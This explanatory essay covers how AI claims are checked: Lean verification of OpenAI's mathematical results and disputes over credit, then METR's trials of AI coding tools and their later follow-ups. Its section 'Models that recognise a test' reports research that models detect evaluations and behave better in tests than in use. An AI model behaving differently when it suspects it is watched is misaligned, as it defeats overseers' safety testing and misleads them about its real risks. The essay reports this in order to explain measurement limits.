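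With a formal proof, a reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true no longer has to follow the argument. But someone still has to make sure that Lean has checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless programmer might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers:

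for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful but reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake, accidentally making a statement too easy, is more dangerous because the statement can then have a valid proof.

Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. The formal statement of the result about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which experts have reviewed. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October 2026, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the blog, the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that the proof worked. Wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false,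 and Lean would then have rejected every attempt to prove it.

Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with complete certificates at 42%, which is a better figure to quote than 45%.

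Someone also has to run the code. The blogger ran out of memory while trying to check Anthropic's 13 million lines, and succeeded only after borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean itself can have faults, and its creator, Leo de Moura, published an account of one in August 2026. These problems are real, but they are small and specific, so people can fix them one at a time.

Mathematics differs from the other cases because a sceptic can run the same Lean code on another computer and get the same answer as OpenAI, without needing access to the model or any opinion of the company. By 10 October, someone outside OpenAI had repeated the check for the zeta function. The argument about AlphaChip has continued since 2021 partly because each side can say that the other ran the test badly.

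### Novelty, credit and importance

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is new or credits earlier work. It would therefore not have prevented the embarrassment of October 2025, when GPT-5's solutions were correct but already known.

OpenAI had similar trouble in August 2026 with ten results that really were new. It announced that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, and amended the claim after mathematicians objected. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two of the disputes. One result improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a box in very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that its central argument came from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. Another result, in group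 theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

Miller called this deliberate and said it pointed to misconduct. The evidence for intent looks thin, at least in the second case. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. The factual complaint is well founded, though, and it resembles the one about the Erdős problems, because both times OpenAI described the state of human knowledge without consulting enough experts.

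Mathematicians also solve many problems by combining published ideas. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the group theory result "creative and at the same time elementary". Readers can agree that the theorem was new and most of its ideas were not, and still disagree about whether to call it a breakthrough or a clever combination of existing ideas.

The importance of the results is also a matter of judgement. Leech and colleagues report that 90 of the 372 problems come from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled the ranking. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One result is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing. For an input of size n, the standard method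 takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, and the new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to slightly less than 1. For any realistic n, the improvement is far below one part in a billion. Aaronson still thinks that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would eventually find uses for some of them.

Many mathematicians worry about whether anyone will understand AI-generated mathematics. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. An advisory group that OpenAI helped assemble asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but rejected this request, arguing that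 it needed the tests to develop tools for science.

Even people who like formal proofs have reservations. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but fear that doing it as fast as possible would cause lasting damage. All of these critics could accept that the theorems are true and still disagree with OpenAI about what mathematics is for, so more Lean code would not settle the disagreement.

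### Models that recognise a test

Companies test whether their models deceive users, help with dangerous requests or break rules when nobody seems to be watching. Newer models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently because of it, a weakness that proofs do not have.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published evidence that models can recognise tests. Some models write that they seem to be in a test. Researchers have also found signs of recognition inside a model's network when its written output doesn't mention it, and found them much more often in tests than in ordinary conversations. The most important evidence comes from experiments that changed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. The model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they encouraged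 it, so recognition was affecting the result.

This resembles Volkswagen's emissions software, except that nobody has to intend it. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not claim that models are aware in any deep sense, only that signs of a test are one more input that can change the output. They measure the effect as a difference:

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in ordinary use

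Suppose a model deceives people in 5% of tests, and its maker wants to show that the rate in use is below 10%. If the differential (the test rate minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, even though the model seemed safe in the test.

More testing of the same kind does not help. A model that behaves well in every test and never in use would score 50% if an evaluator mixed test-like and realistic situations equally and published only the average. So would a model that behaves well half the time in both. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to compare behaviour in the two kinds of situation, which requires realistic situations that the model does not recognise as tests. These are difficult to build, and probably get harder as models improve.

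The problem weakens some conclusions much more than others. A model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of doing it, whether or not it recognised the test. A low rate of bad behaviour is harder to interpret, because it may describe only how the model behaves in tests. A Lean proof is unaffected, since the theorem is true whether or not the model knew that OpenAI was testing it.

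## AI coding tools: the 2025 finding that they slowed developers

AI coding tools write, explain and fix code. The simplest ones suggest the next few lines as a developer types. Agents, which many more developers began using in 2025, carry out an instruction by editing files and running tests with little further help.

Early experiments found that developers worked much faster with AI coding tools. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Many people took this as proof that the tools were overrated. By February 2026 METR thought that newer tools probably did save time, but people were still citing the 19% figure that summer.

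### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) aimed to fix two problems with earlier research. Some experiments had used artificial tasks. In one, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, but AI models had probably seen many similar programs in training. Other studies counted lines of code or pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). AI can raise those counts without getting more work done, for example by writing wordier code.

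The METR team recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The team then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

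Developers reported their own working times, including any corrections after another developer had reviewed the code. The team then estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% estimate adjusts for the AI tasks being slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The interval is wide and only just excludes zero, so the trial is reasonable evidence that AI slowed these developers but doesn't establish by how much.

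Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.

### Developers thought they had been faster

The developers did not notice the slowdown:

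| | Effect of AI on time per task |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

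This mistake helps explain how an optional tool could slow anyone down. If the developers had known that AI was making them slower, they could have stopped using it.

### What the study said it did not show

Becker and colleagues listed three conclusions that readers should not draw from their study: that AI failed to speed up most software developers, that it failed to speed up people in other kinds of work, and that future models would fail to help the same developers on the same projects.

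The researchers had good reasons for this caution. The developers knew their code unusually well, and AI seemed to slow them most on the tasks they knew best. One developer thought AI had saved three hours on a programming feature they had never used before. The results were compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The researchers also acknowledged that developers who relied heavily on AI might have been less likely to join the study.

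Many headlines left all this out. In July 2026, a year after the study and five months after METR published its own follow-up, the Chinese portal Sina carried *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which translates roughly as "AI-written code lowers developers' efficiency by 19%." The item said that the developers were experienced and worked on open-source projects, but the headline referred to developers in general.

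### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
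| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed after the first trial is somewhat stronger. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from +19% to −18% only about one time in 40. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but the tasks and pay also differed, and six of the original developers did not return.

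At least one academic review got the result wrong. *Vibe Coding*, published in August 2026, said the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". That estimate had changed from 19% more time to 18% less. METR wrote the new figure as "a speedup of -18%", and a reader who missed the minus sign could easily have thought the two results agreed.

### The missing tasks and developers

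METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because of selection effects, which occur when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI.

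Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 3.8 hours and the other three to half an hour:

| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten tasks | 40 hours | 28.1 hours | 30% |
| The seven tasks with small gains | 28 hours | 26.6 hours | 5% |

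If AI saves a developer 30% of their time overall, but the developer withholds the three tasks with the largest gains, even a perfectly run trial could find a saving of only 5%. One participant described doing almost exactly this, avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse, according to METR (2026). A developer who expects to lose many hours by working without AI needs more money to agree to do so. Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

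Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, does something else for 50 minutes while it works, and then checks the result for 15 minutes. The task took either 20 minutes or 70, depending on whether the wait is counted. If it would have taken an hour without AI, the agent either cut the time by two thirds or increased it by a sixth.

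METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That seems likely, but this conclusion assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave reason to doubt their judgement. Developers might also refuse to work without AI because it makes work more pleasant, even if it saves no time.

In an outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that the developers had some idea of where AI helped, but the evidence is weak because TFD tried different cut-offs and chose one that made the difference larger.

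TFD also made a crude adjustment for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, the overall speed-up would be about 20%. TFD did not offer this as a best guess, and the true figure could be higher because the sample does not show how much time AI would have saved on tasks like the one that went from 20 hours to two.

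### Wrong, or out of date?

The follow-up doesn't show that the 2025 result was wrong. It tested newer tools, so both results could be correct, just as two versions of Epic's sepsis model could perform differently on the same patients. To overturn the 2025 result, someone would have to find a serious fault in the trial, or repeat it with the same tools and similar developers and get a different result.

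The METR team examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including flaws in their own experiment. For example, an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause, because most of the developers used similar editors with and without AI, and they still slowed down by 24%. Other ways of estimating the effect gave similar results. The study had only 16 developers, so chance or the kind of people who signed up could still have contributed to the result.

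In early 2025, AI probably slowed experienced developers on code they knew well. It was reasonable to cite the trial that summer as evidence about the tools then in use. By the summer of 2026, it was a mistake to cite the trial as evidence that AI slows developers, even though nobody had refuted its result.

Becker and colleagues had written that significant speed-ups might come soon if progress continued. Their early tests suggested that agents could often do the core of a task by themselves but left out work such as documentation and tests. The follow-up is also going out of date, since developers have had another year of new models since it began.

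### What people reported in 2026

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they got done with it (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026).

Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but this adds little value if the researcher would not otherwise have bothered with the chart.

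These answers are weak evidence of the true gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen users may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

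That trial found a gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured time savings. The gap comes from the same 16 developers and the same old tools as the slowdown, so it may be equally out of date. METR knew of no other study that had compared perceived and measured savings in the same group of developers. The trial is a good reason not to treat self-reports as measurements, but subtracting 40 points from a developer's estimate today wouldn't reliably correct it.

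### More code, but not clearly more software

Faster coding does not necessarily mean that a company produces more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses work records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison assumes that the firms' output would otherwise have followed similar paths.

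After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the finished pieces had become larger.

They attribute the difference to code review. In a simplified case, a team writes and reviews 100 changes a week. If agents raise the number written to 123 but reviewers can still handle only 100, the team releases no more than before. In the real data, reviews also took longer after firms adopted agents, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* cites similar records from 22,000 developers, in which review times and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output.

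METR's trials could not have detected this bottleneck because they counted the time of the developer who wrote the code but not the reviewer's. A developer could therefore be faster by METR's measure without the project as a whole moving faster. Chen and Stratton's result could also change if firms hire more reviewers or come to trust AI to review code.

### METR's measurements in November 2026

In November 2026 METR published three more pieces of evidence, each measuring something different. The first measures what AI can do alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates models' time horizons. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In METR's original data, the horizons of leading models doubled about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated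 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in the November update and found that growth was still exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

This makes it much less likely that the 2025 slowdown still applies, but it does not measure how much faster developers work, because they still have to decide what to build and check the result. Models are also weaker where success is harder to define. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

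The exact time horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but hardly changed how fast they double.

The second measurement covers a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate is for the pace of capabilities progress, not the speed of each developer. Outsiders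 cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The third, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is closest to the original trials. Researchers gave every participant the same task, speeding up a model-training script, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

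This design avoids much of the selection problem, because participants cannot withhold tasks and nobody has to work without AI. Counting only active human time also helps with timing agents. But the pilot covered a single task, on which success was easy to measure, and it compared one model with another, so it cannot update the 19% figure. Updating it would still require some developers to work without AI, and METR expects such trials to become more expensive as the extra work involved grows.
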